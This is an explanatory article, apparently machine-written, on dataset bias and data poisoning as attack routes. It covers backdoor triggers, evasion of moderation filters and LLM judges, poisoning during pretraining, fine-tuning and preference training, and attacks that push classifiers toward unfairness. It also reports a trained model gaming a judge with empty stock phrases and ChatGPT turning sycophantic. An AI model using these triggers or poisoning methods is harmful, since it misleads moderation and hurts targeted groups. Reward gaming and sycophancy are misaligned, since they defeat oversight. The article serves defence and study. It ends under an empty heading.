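# Biased training data as an attack surface: how dataset bias is exploited and how well-formed poisoned data is filtered

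## What do dataset bias and data poisoning mean?

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a machine-learning model's training data and what the model should learn. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Both affect the model because it learns its behaviour from examples rather than programmed rules. It can learn any regularity in the examples that helps with prediction, even an unwanted one.

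One small example is a program that marks online comments as toxic or harmless. Dixon, Li and colleagues built it at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, using 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make a reader leave the discussion.

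Such a classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a comment goes in, a score comes out, and the training program compares the score with the raters' label and shifts the parameters a little so that the error shrinks. It does this over the whole dataset, usually many times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error

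$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a comment, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the score and $\ell$ a penalty for getting the label wrong. Nothing in this sum represents *why* a comment is toxic, so a word that merely tends to accompany the label can reduce the error as well as a real insult does. And each example counts the same, whoever wrote it.

### Three kinds of dataset bias

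Datasets can have too little data on some groups and topics. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) reports that a public set of Wikipedia comments has 21,384 labelled toxic and only 689 labelled "threat", or about one threat for every 31 toxic comments. A classifier trained on this set has few examples from which to learn what a threat looks like.

The dataset is old, but thin coverage remains a problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages. Two of them were versions of Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model. The smaller version missed 15% of hateful English statements that contain no slur, profanity or open insult, and 72% of such statements in Hindi written with Latin letters. The larger version missed 9% and 77%. Scarce training data is probably the reason, but the test did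 not measure what caused the errors. Qwen3Guard's makers also built it to screen requests to chatbots, which is a somewhat different task.

A second kind of bias is the spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task. In Dixon and colleagues' data the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same collection were toxic. Together these figures give the share of comments with the word that were toxic:

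$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

In the training data, the word "gay" was strong evidence of toxicity, so early versions of the classifier gave the harmless statement "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

Careless collection is only one source of such correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations created by sampling from those that already exist in the world. Gay people are frequent targets of abuse, so even a representative sample of comments could link mentions of them to abuse. The data does not match the task, and collecting more of the same kind would not fix that.

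Newer moderation systems share the weakness of Dixon and colleagues' classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries and found that they frequently relied on identity words such as "black". Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service marked 385 of the 400 as toxic. In 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, which flagged between 20% and 69% of harmless comments that superficially resemble hate speech, depending on the model and the language.

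The third kind is one-sided content or labels. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known hate-speech dataset in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on that dataset by learning one person's habits.

Labels are biased too, because people assign them. In Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from a defunct commenting platform, about ten annotators rated each comment, and the label is the fraction who called it toxic (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). Ten different annotators could have produced a different label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that annotators with stronger racist beliefs called anti-Black posts toxic less often than other annotators did, and called posts in African American English toxic more often.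 *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in all five sets of labelled tweets it studied. Classifiers trained on them tended to call tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues still list annotators' beliefs among the ways moderation goes wrong.

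### Poisoning and backdoors

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. If the attacker controls the model itself, NIST calls this model poisoning. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers do not always distinguish the two. The difference matters for judging risk because many outsiders can reach the data but very few can reach the training code.

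Data poisoning is older than modern language models. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate mail.

In the crudest method, label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with the wrong label, such as abusive comments marked harmless. A careful reviewer can spot these. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label a human judge would give it, and the attacker influences the model through the choice of content. NIST notes that these attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they are harder to detect.

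A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The first poisoning attack of this type, BadNets (2017), put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In a comment classifier, the trigger could be a phrase that makes the model label any comment containing it as harmless. Early triggers for language models were odd strings of characters. Fendley and colleagues describe later triggers that are sentence structures, which can't be found by searching for suspicious words.

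Researchers express the size of an attack as a poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker supplied. The rate depends on whether they count examples or tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. In a typical set-up of *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language models, ten poisoned examples make up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens.

### Who can add data at each training stage

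A comment classifier may train once, on one dataset, but a large language model goes through several training stages, and different people can access each one.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in text mostly collected from the web, so anyone who publishes online may contribute without being asked. An attacker does not need a website, because they can leave comments on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies such comments and estimates that an attempt on a page from Common Crawl, a public web archive, has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training set. That chance is small, but an attacker who tried every page would reach more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to one recent training collection (0.067%).

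Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often rely on crowdworkers and open-source contributors for these examples, and that vetting them is difficult. *PoisonForge* assumes an even simpler route, in which a developer downloads an unverified dataset from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Because the fine-tuning set is small, even a handful of examples is a noticeable share of it.

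Preference training uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Some raters are paid annotators and others are ordinary users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Where a company trains on its users' ratings, an attacker can reach this stage as an ordinary user, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats every stage after pretraining as out of reach for an arbitrary participant on the web. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can choose only the prompt and the vote, while the model writes the answer. A few hundred such interactions led a 7-billion-parameter model to assert invented facts.

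To find the upper limit of the effect, the same researchers also put false answers directly in a tenth of the 2,000 training examples. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. One person could not supply anywhere near a tenth of a large service's data, although Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Trolls, who deliberately supply abusive, misleading or wrongly labelled data, need only the same access as other contributors.

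Ratings can also skew a model without anyone intending it. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that an update to ChatGPT had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The company thought this was one of several changes that may together have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's sycophancy.

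### What attackers want and what they know

An attacker may only want to lower a model's accuracy, which NIST calls an availability attack. Developers can usually notice this because the standard performance figures fall. An attacker who flips labels may also need to alter a large share of the data.

Harm to one group is harder to notice. NIST uses the term subpopulation poisoning for attacks on all inputs of a certain kind, which in a comment classifier could mean all comments in one dialect. Suppose 2% of comments are in that dialect and poisoning changes half of the classifier's labels for them from right to wrong. Overall accuracy drops by one percentage point, which a developer could easily put down to chance.

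Other attackers want to promote a claim or a brand. In *PoisonForge*, the model includes the attacker's content in its answers for one task and behaves normally elsewhere. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models' preferences shifted in the same direction. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the shift in the larger of these models. An attacker who wants to choose when the attack takes effect will plant a hidden trigger. Ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so an accuracy test does not reveal the attack.

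Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. Real attackers rarely know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what any user can see, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Some developers publish their data sources and filters, so even an outsider who posts comments can learn where the data comes from and run the filters themselves. Graf and colleagues raise this as a risk for open projects, but nobody has yet measured how much it helps attackers.

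### Accident, exploitation and planting

A dataset bias can be accidental, accidental but exploited, or planted. The link between "gay" and toxicity in the Wikipedia comments arose by accident. If someone had noticed it and used it to get harmless posts taken down, they would have been deliberately exploiting an accidental bias. A natural backdoor is an extreme case of accidental bias, in which a feature of an unpoisoned dataset works like a trigger. If someone had instead created the link by submitting thousands of abusive comments containing the word, that would have been poisoning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats a backdoor's trigger as one more spurious correlation, which an adversary introduced by distorting the sample.

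To repair the bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity words, about 3.5% of the enlarged dataset. On test sentences about identity groups, the probability that a toxic sentence scored above a harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, with almost no change on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help. The modest gain came from a small, targeted addition, which attackers can make too. Attackers can also respond to a repair by adding new data, which does not happen when the bias is accidental.

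Developers have long removed corrupted data, which is visibly damaged or meaningless text such as gibberish or broken encoding. NIST explains that many defences against poisoning similarly assume that poisoned samples differ from ordinary ones. These defences do worse against stealthy attacks. A fluent, correctly formatted comment with a slanted message is well-formed data, so it passes every check of format, language and fluency, whatever its content. When Graf and colleagues replaced real comments on archived pages with an attacker's text, 5.5% of the pages passed a standard set of filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. They did not find this difference significant.

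## How can an attacker use a bias that is already in the data?

An attacker can use a dataset bias without adding or changing any training data. For example, if a word happens to appear mostly in harmless comments in the dataset, a moderation model can learn this spurious correlation. An attacker who discovers the correlation can then add the word to an abusive comment so that the model lets the comment through. Because the attack takes place after training, a developer cannot prevent it by checking who contributed the data.

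Besides the spurious correlation, the dataset usually contains the features that the developer wants the model to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that models often rely on the spurious feature anyway because it can be simpler to learn, and can be more reliable when the relevant features are noisy. For example, a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs often relies on the background instead of the bird.

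### A toy example

Suppose a comment filter learns from 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic comments by counting how many comments of each class contain a given word. The word "knitting" appears in 190 harmless comments and 10 toxic ones, perhaps because the developer collected many of the harmless comments from a craft forum. The word is 19 times as common in harmless comments, and the filter turns this ratio into a weight by taking its logarithm:

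$$\ln\frac{190/1000}{10/1000}=\ln 19\approx 2.9$$

To judge a new comment, the filter adds up the weights of its words. Suppose the insults in a comment add up to 2.0 in favour of "toxic". With classes of equal size, that corresponds to an 88% probability that the comment is toxic, so the filter removes it. If the writer adds the word "knitting", the total becomes 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9, the probability falls to 28%, and the filter leaves the comment up even though it is as insulting as before.

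Researchers have found similar weaknesses in modern classifiers, even though these classifiers can use context and do not keep a separate weight for each word.

### Natural backdoors in image classifiers

Much of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers. The main studies date from 2022 and 2023, so these classifiers are older than today's. Many were trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or on CIFAR-10, which has very small images in ten classes.

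Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker can make an ImageNet classifier label a picture of something else "tennis ball" by inserting a tennis ball into it. They give no success rate, and the example is slightly ambiguous because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. A clearer example, which they take from earlier work, uses CIFAR-10, where most deer have antlers. Adding antlers to pictures of other things made models more likely to label them "deer".

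Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used real photographs instead of edited ones. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's training set show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four different classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some of the photographs showed bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still answered "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers picked photographs that fooled all four classifiers, so the result does not measure how often a feeder has this effect.

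To find such features, they split a classifier's score for each class into components, which roughly correspond to groups of similar training pictures. A person then looked at ten components per class and marked those that mainly showed something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas.

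In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for triggers in 56 downloaded models, most of them image and text classifiers, that had been trained on unpoisoned data. Their program adjusted a trigger until it changed the model's answer on as many of a small set of ordinary inputs as possible. The researchers then tested the trigger on the full test set. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering only 0.9% of the picture made one classifier give the chosen answer for 94% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a film-review classifier's answer on 90% of the test reviews.

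Some of the 315 are less impressive. One type of trigger blends half of a picture from another class into the input, and Tao and colleagues say they are not surprised that this nearly always works.

The researchers also checked whether the triggers were quirks of individual models. They built triggers on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on other models with different designs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The models were trained on the same data, so the data is probably the main cause.

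Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use the term "natural backdoor" in a different sense. They searched ImageNet and Open Images, another public photo collection, for everyday objects that often appear with many other objects. Jeans, for example, often appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. Their program represented each dataset as a network of objects, weighted each link by the number of photographs that show both objects, and picked out the best-connected objects.

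To turn such an object into a trigger, however, the researchers relabelled photographs that contained it, poisoning 20% of the examples. This is data poisoning, even though every photograph is genuine. On Open Images, the resulting models gave the attacker's label to 68% of the pictures with the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72%, compared with 79% without the backdoor. The study shows that a computer can quickly search a public dataset for candidate triggers, but it does not prove that unmodified data contains usable ones.

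### Annotation artefacts in text

Text datasets also contain spurious correlations, including some, called annotation artefacts, that come from the way annotators work. A well-known example is in SNLI, a 2015 dataset of sentence pairs used to train models to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote each second sentence to fit a given label, and an easy way to write a contradiction is to use a negative word such as "nobody". A model can therefore learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears.

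Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used a search program to find single words that change a model's answer when added to the start of the second sentence in a pair. Adding "nobody" reduced the accuracy of three models on entailment pairs, where the first sentence implies the second, from about 90% to 0.5% or less. One of the models labelled 99.4% of these pairs "contradiction".

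"Nobody" is a negative word and could really change the meaning of a sentence, but "championship" contradicts nothing and also reduced all three models' accuracy to below 1%. On pairs that were already contradictions, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

A bare "nobody" at the start of a sentence looks odd to a human reader, so *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for triggers that read more naturally. These triggers were somewhat less effective overall, but they still reduced a model's accuracy on SNLI's entailment and neutral pairs to almost zero. When the researchers attached triggers to ordinary text, 61% of human raters found the new ones more natural than the older ones.

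### Language models as judges

The SNLI models are small and long out of date. Large language models now do many classification jobs, including judging other models' answers. These judgments can also serve as the reward signal for training another model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave LLM judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content. The response was a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one. A judge should reject them all. The table shows how often each of five judges accepted these responses on a set of factual and commonsense questions, first averaged over ten responses and then for the most successful one.

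| Judge | Average accepted | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The two open models did far worse than o1 and Claude 4, but no judge in the table was perfect. On a second set of questions, o1 accepted one of the stock phrases 10.8% of the time.

All five judge models are now old. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a March 2026 review, still lists the weakness but relies on the 2025 results. It also describes an attack on moderation that closely resembles the toy example. Positive emojis made judge models more likely to classify a text as benign, and negative emojis made them less likely to do so.

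It is less clear that dataset bias causes these failures. Stock phrases precede many correct solutions, so a model could plausibly have learned to associate them with correctness. Zhao and colleagues suspect a similar cause for one-word headings in other languages, which are common in question-and-answer datasets, but they did not trace the behaviour to training data.

Researchers have done more direct work on preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. They have found that these models favour long answers and flattering ones, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) connects such biases to the training data.

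### How a natural backdoor differs from an ordinary error

Most of a classifier's mistakes are of little use to an attacker. If a filter misses 5% of abusive comments at random, it also misses 5% of the attacker's. But an attacker who knows a trigger that works 90% of the time can get 90% of their comments past the same filter, even though it still misses only 5% of the abusive comments in ordinary test data.

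Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four properties, whether or not someone planted it. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger makes it give a wrong answer, the same trigger works on most inputs, and a person would still give the altered input its original label. The reusable trigger separates natural backdoors from many other attacks, which need a new calculation for each input. The trigger can be plainly visible if it does not change what a person thinks the input shows.

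Ordinary testing easily misses the problem because the test data usually comes from the same source as the training data. In both ImageNet's training and test pictures, a hummingbird feeder normally appears with a hummingbird, so relying on the feeder doesn't lower a classifier's test accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues warn that developers are likely to notice the error only once the classifier is in use.

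### Does the attacker need access to the model or the data?

An attacker first has to find the correlation, which seems to require the model or its training data. Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and a few sample inputs. Getting a copy is no obstacle if anyone can download the model, and the attacker may not need sample inputs. *MINIMAL* (2021) extracted triggers for SNLI from a model alone by first constructing an artificial "typical" input for each class.

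If the model is closed, the attacker can search for triggers on a substitute model. Wallace and colleagues used only two of their three SNLI models in the search. On entailment pairs, the triggers lowered the third model's accuracy by 90 percentage points on average, slightly more than for the other two. But all three models had learned from the same public dataset. An attacker has less information about a model trained on private data, and the empty responses that usually fooled Llama 3 rarely fooled Claude 4.

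An attacker can sometimes find a bias using only a judge model's verdicts. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness of judges by accident while training another model with a judge's verdicts as its reward. That model's answers shrank to stock opening phrases of fewer than 30 tokens because the judge kept approving them. The training process found these phrases using only the verdicts.

Such training involves many verdicts, and an ordinary user of a comment platform would lose the account after far fewer. Commercial moderation services are more exposed, since Hartmann and colleagues could send them about five million queries from outside. Restricting access makes the search slower and more expensive but does not remove the correlation.

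### Why removing outliers does not help

In the toy example, the 190 harmless comments about knitting are genuine, correctly labelled and typical of their class, so a defence that removes unusual examples would keep them. The unusual examples are the ten toxic comments that mention knitting. If the developer deleted these ten as outliers, the attack would become easier, because the word's weight would rise from 2.9 to about 5.2 (with one added to each count to avoid dividing by zero).

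Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that a defender can't tell a trigger from any other feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. The tests on natural backdoors fit this view. Tao and colleagues ran three existing scanners for planted backdoors on their 56 models. The best scanner found 65 natural backdoors, while their own method found 315. They also tried a detector that blends each incoming picture with others and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. Against one common type of natural trigger, the detector missed at least a fifth of the altered pictures in 17 of 20 models.

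Even a filter that finds many of the examples responsible for an attack may do little to stop it. In the relabelling experiment by Wenger and colleagues, the best of four defences identified 65% of the poisoned pictures. When the researchers deleted the pictures it had flagged and retrained the models, the attack's success rate fell by only 4% on average.

### What does help

The most direct remedy is to add counterexamples, which contain the spurious feature but have the opposite label. In the toy example, the developer could add 180 toxic comments that mention knitting and 180 harmless comments that do not mention it. The word would then appear in 190 of 1,180 comments in each class, so its weight would be ln 1 = 0.

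Zhao and colleagues did something similar for models that judge answers. To 160,000 examples of judged answers, they added 20,000 counterexamples, which were responses containing only an opening sentence and labelled as wrong. None of these sentences was identical to a phrase used in the test. On one set of questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model accepted a certain stock phrase 20.3% of the time. Training on the 160,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 10.9%, and including the counterexamples reduced it to 2.0%, so about half of the improvement came from the ordinary training. The counterexamples did not make the model too strict, as its verdicts still agreed very well with those of human judges (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

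Counterexamples work best when they target a known bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* notes that generic counterexamples sometimes fail because they are not diverse enough.

Tao and colleagues tested a related method called hardening, which keeps generating new triggers during retraining so that the model learns to ignore them. For one CIFAR-10 model, this reduced the success rate of small patches from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Hardening had no effect on triggers that blend two pictures, which still succeeded every time.

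Reweighting keeps the existing data but counts some examples more than others. To make "knitting" equally common in both classes, at 10% of each, the developer would have to count each of the ten toxic comments about knitting ten times. The word's weight would again be zero, but the filter would depend heavily on those ten comments and anything else they shared. A very large model may memorise such exceptions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Reweighting also requires the developer to know which examples contain the feature. Neuhaus and colleagues considered it for ImageNet but decided it would take too much manual labelling.

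In one test, broader training data made a classifier less reliant on spurious features. The score was the probability that a classifier rates a real picture of a class above a picture that contains only the spurious feature, so a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier trained only on the standard ImageNet scored 0.850. A version first trained on a much larger ImageNet, in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, scored 0.917. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images did no better, so size alone was not enough.

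Neuhaus and colleagues also developed a repair that needs no retraining. It identifies the part of a class's score that comes from the spurious feature and stops that part from counting in favour of the class. This raised the weakest classifier's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Stronger classifiers gained less, typically 0.03 or under, and lost almost no accuracy.

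The repair works only for features that someone has already found, so an attacker can still exploit any one that the developer has missed. Training on broader data doesn't require finding the features first, but its effect is uneven. Classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet still often mistook a US flag for a flagpole and an ordinary shopfront for a bookshop.

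## How can added data make a model biased against a group?

An attacker can add records to a training set so that the trained model treats one group of people worse than another. This may create a new bias or enlarge one already in the data. Most research concerns classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The attacker usually wants the classifier to stay accurate overall, because a developer who sees good accuracy is less likely to investigate.

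*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests that an attacker could profit from biased credit decisions, or could make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it. Attackers may have easy access to the data. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) mentions online surveys, where a few ill-intentioned respondents can supply false records, and developers who choose their own training data in a discriminatory way.

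### Two measures of unfairness

Researchers measure unfairness by comparing a model's decisions for two groups, here called A and B. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the model approves an applicant, and $Y=1$ that approval would be correct, for example because the applicant would repay the loan. The statistical parity difference is the gap between the groups' approval rates:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid B)\big|$$

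It is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The equal opportunity difference compares only the applicants who deserve approval:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A,\,Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid B,\,Y=1)\big|$$

The two measures can give different results. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those people. The statistical parity difference is 0.10, but the equal opportunity difference is zero.

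Some studies use a stricter measure, the equalized odds difference, which also compares how often the model wrongly approves people in each group and takes the larger of the two gaps. Researchers abbreviate both this and the equal opportunity difference as "EOD", so results for the two measures are easy to confuse.

### Why a small group is easier to harm

Suppose a lender's training data contains 2,000 past decisions about group A, of which 1,200 were approvals, and 200 about group B, of which 100 were approvals. The approval rates are 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. If an attacker adds 50 rejections to group B, its rate falls to 100 out of 250, or 40%, and the gap doubles to 20 points. Adding the 50 rejections to group A instead would lower its rate by only 1.5 points, to 58.5%.

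In general, if a group has $n$ records and an approval rate $r$, adding $k$ rejections lowers the rate by

$$r\cdot\frac{k}{n+k}.$$

The attacker would need to add 400 rejections instead of 50 to lower group A's rate by 10 points. Group B's small size therefore makes it vulnerable, even if every original record is accurate.

The 50 records make up only 2.2% of the enlarged dataset, but they could matter legally. Solans and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the other group's. The attack lowers the ratio from 50/60, or 0.83, to 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the required 0.8.

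A trained model may not reproduce these rates exactly, because it also uses income and other features. An attacker can have more influence on the model by choosing the features of the added records as well as their labels.

### Three attacks on classifiers

Solans and colleagues treat the choice of poisoned records as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the lower level, the developer trains a model on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, which gives parameters $\theta$. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the poisoned records that make the following sum as large as possible on a separate set of clean records:

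$$\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\text{approve}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j\in A}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),\text{reject}\big)$$

The penalty $\ell$ is large when the model's decision differs from the decision written next to it in the formula. The sum therefore grows when the model rejects people in group B and approves people in group A, regardless of which decision each person deserves. The factor $\lambda$ is the size of B divided by the size of A, so that both groups count equally.

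The researchers tested the attack on 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS, a widely used dataset about 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which records whether each was rearrested within two years. On both, the attack widened the gap between the groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. On the synthetic data, the attack worked better when the groups already differed a lot. A standard poisoning attack designed to reduce accuracy had much less effect on fairness.

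The attacker did not need the developer's model, because poison designed for a substitute model also worked. But once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the substitute-based attack became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough for a developer to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had only a limited effect on decision trees.

Mehrabi and colleagues use a different objective, which lets the attacker choose how much to damage accuracy and how much to damage fairness:

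$$\ell_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,d)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error. In the second, $z$ is 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for the others, and $d$ measures how far a person is on the approval side of the model's dividing line. The covariance of $z$ and $d$ is large when the model tends to favour the advantaged group. A larger $\lambda$ gives this covariance more weight.

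They also propose an anchoring attack, which needs no such formula. The attacker picks a real person in the data and adds very similar records from the same group with the opposite label. For rejected members of the advantaged group, the attacker adds approved lookalikes, and for approved members of the disadvantaged group, rejected ones. This shifts the dividing line for similar people too.

The tests used COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a dataset about drug use, with groups defined by gender. The covariance attack harmed fairness most. The anchoring attack was subtler and usually harmed fairness more than an attack using the objective of Solans and colleagues. As in the earlier study, an attack aimed only at accuracy did little harm to fairness.

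*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) describes a newer attack on the same three datasets. The attack adds records whose label matches the group, with approvals for the advantaged group and rejections for the other. Chan and Tong prove that enough of these records, with suitably chosen features, will make one simple type of classifier decide by group alone. The proof assumes that the attacker can add as many records as needed.

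Their program generates 100 candidate sets of poisoned data and scores each by the relative increase in unfairness, minus a penalty if performance falls. With the settings they used, a 10% relative fall in performance cancels a 10% relative rise in unfairness. This penalty is a weak restraint, because a rise in unfairness from 0.1 to 0.8 is a 700% increase, which outweighs almost any loss of performance.

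The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for logistic regression models under the new attack and under the version of the anchoring attack that harmed fairness most. Half of the records were poisoned.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Anchoring | −6.5 | +37.2 | +37.0 |
| German credit | New attack | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
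| Drug use | Anchoring | −14.5 | +38.5 | +43.9 |
| Drug use | New attack | −24.4 | +78.7 | +83.4 |
| COMPAS | Anchoring | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| COMPAS | New attack | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |

The new attack is clearly stronger, and unlike the anchoring attack it also works well on decision trees. But Chan and Tong say it uses a small fraction of poisoned data and preserves performance, which does not fit these figures. In eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, accuracy fell by 18 to 42 points, and few developers would deploy such a model without asking what had gone wrong. In the other, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the statistical parity difference rose by 11.4. Chan and Tong also tested smaller amounts of poison, and the new attack generally remained stronger than the old ones.

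### A limit that no training method can beat

These experiments leave open whether a better training method could resist such attacks. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that in some situations none can. (They call any altered data "corrupted", even if it is well-formed.)

In their model, each training record independently has a probability $\alpha$ of falling into the attacker's hands. The attacker knows the clean data, the true distribution and the training method, and may replace the captured records with anything at all, but cannot choose which records to capture. The developer sees only the resulting dataset. Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population. The theorem states that there are learning problems in which, whatever method the developer uses, an attacker can achieve the following with a probability of at least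 one half. The trained classifier is as accurate as any available classifier can be, but its statistical parity difference exceeds that of another, equally accurate classifier by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\,1\right\}.$$

If the attacker controls 1% of the records and the groups are equally large, the bound is 1 percentage point. It rises to 5 points if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, and to 50 points if that group makes up 1%. More data does not help, because the bound does not depend on the size of the dataset.

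The proof uses two imaginary populations that differ only in a few rare kinds of people, but each has a different best classifier. The attacker replaces the captured records with mirror images of these rare cases, so that the poisoned data looks the same whichever population it came from. The developer can't tell which population that was, so for at least one of them the developer's method will choose the wrong classifier at least half the time. The group's size matters because the same number of records is a larger share of a smaller group. In the loan example, 1% of all records is 22 records, which is 1.1% of group A but 11% of group B.

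Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result for the equal opportunity difference. This result depends on the share of the population who belong to the smaller group *and* deserve approval, which is even smaller than the group's total share.

This worst-case result shows that difficult problems exist, but it doesn't apply to every dataset with a small group. For example, a model that approves everybody is perfectly fair by both measures, whatever the attacker does. Earlier researchers have also recovered fair models when only the labels or only the group memberships were wrong. But the bound is about right for the worst case, because the researchers also describe training methods that, given enough data, keep the extra unfairness within a constant multiple of $\alpha/P_0$ against any attacker of this kind.

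### Why overall accuracy hides the harm

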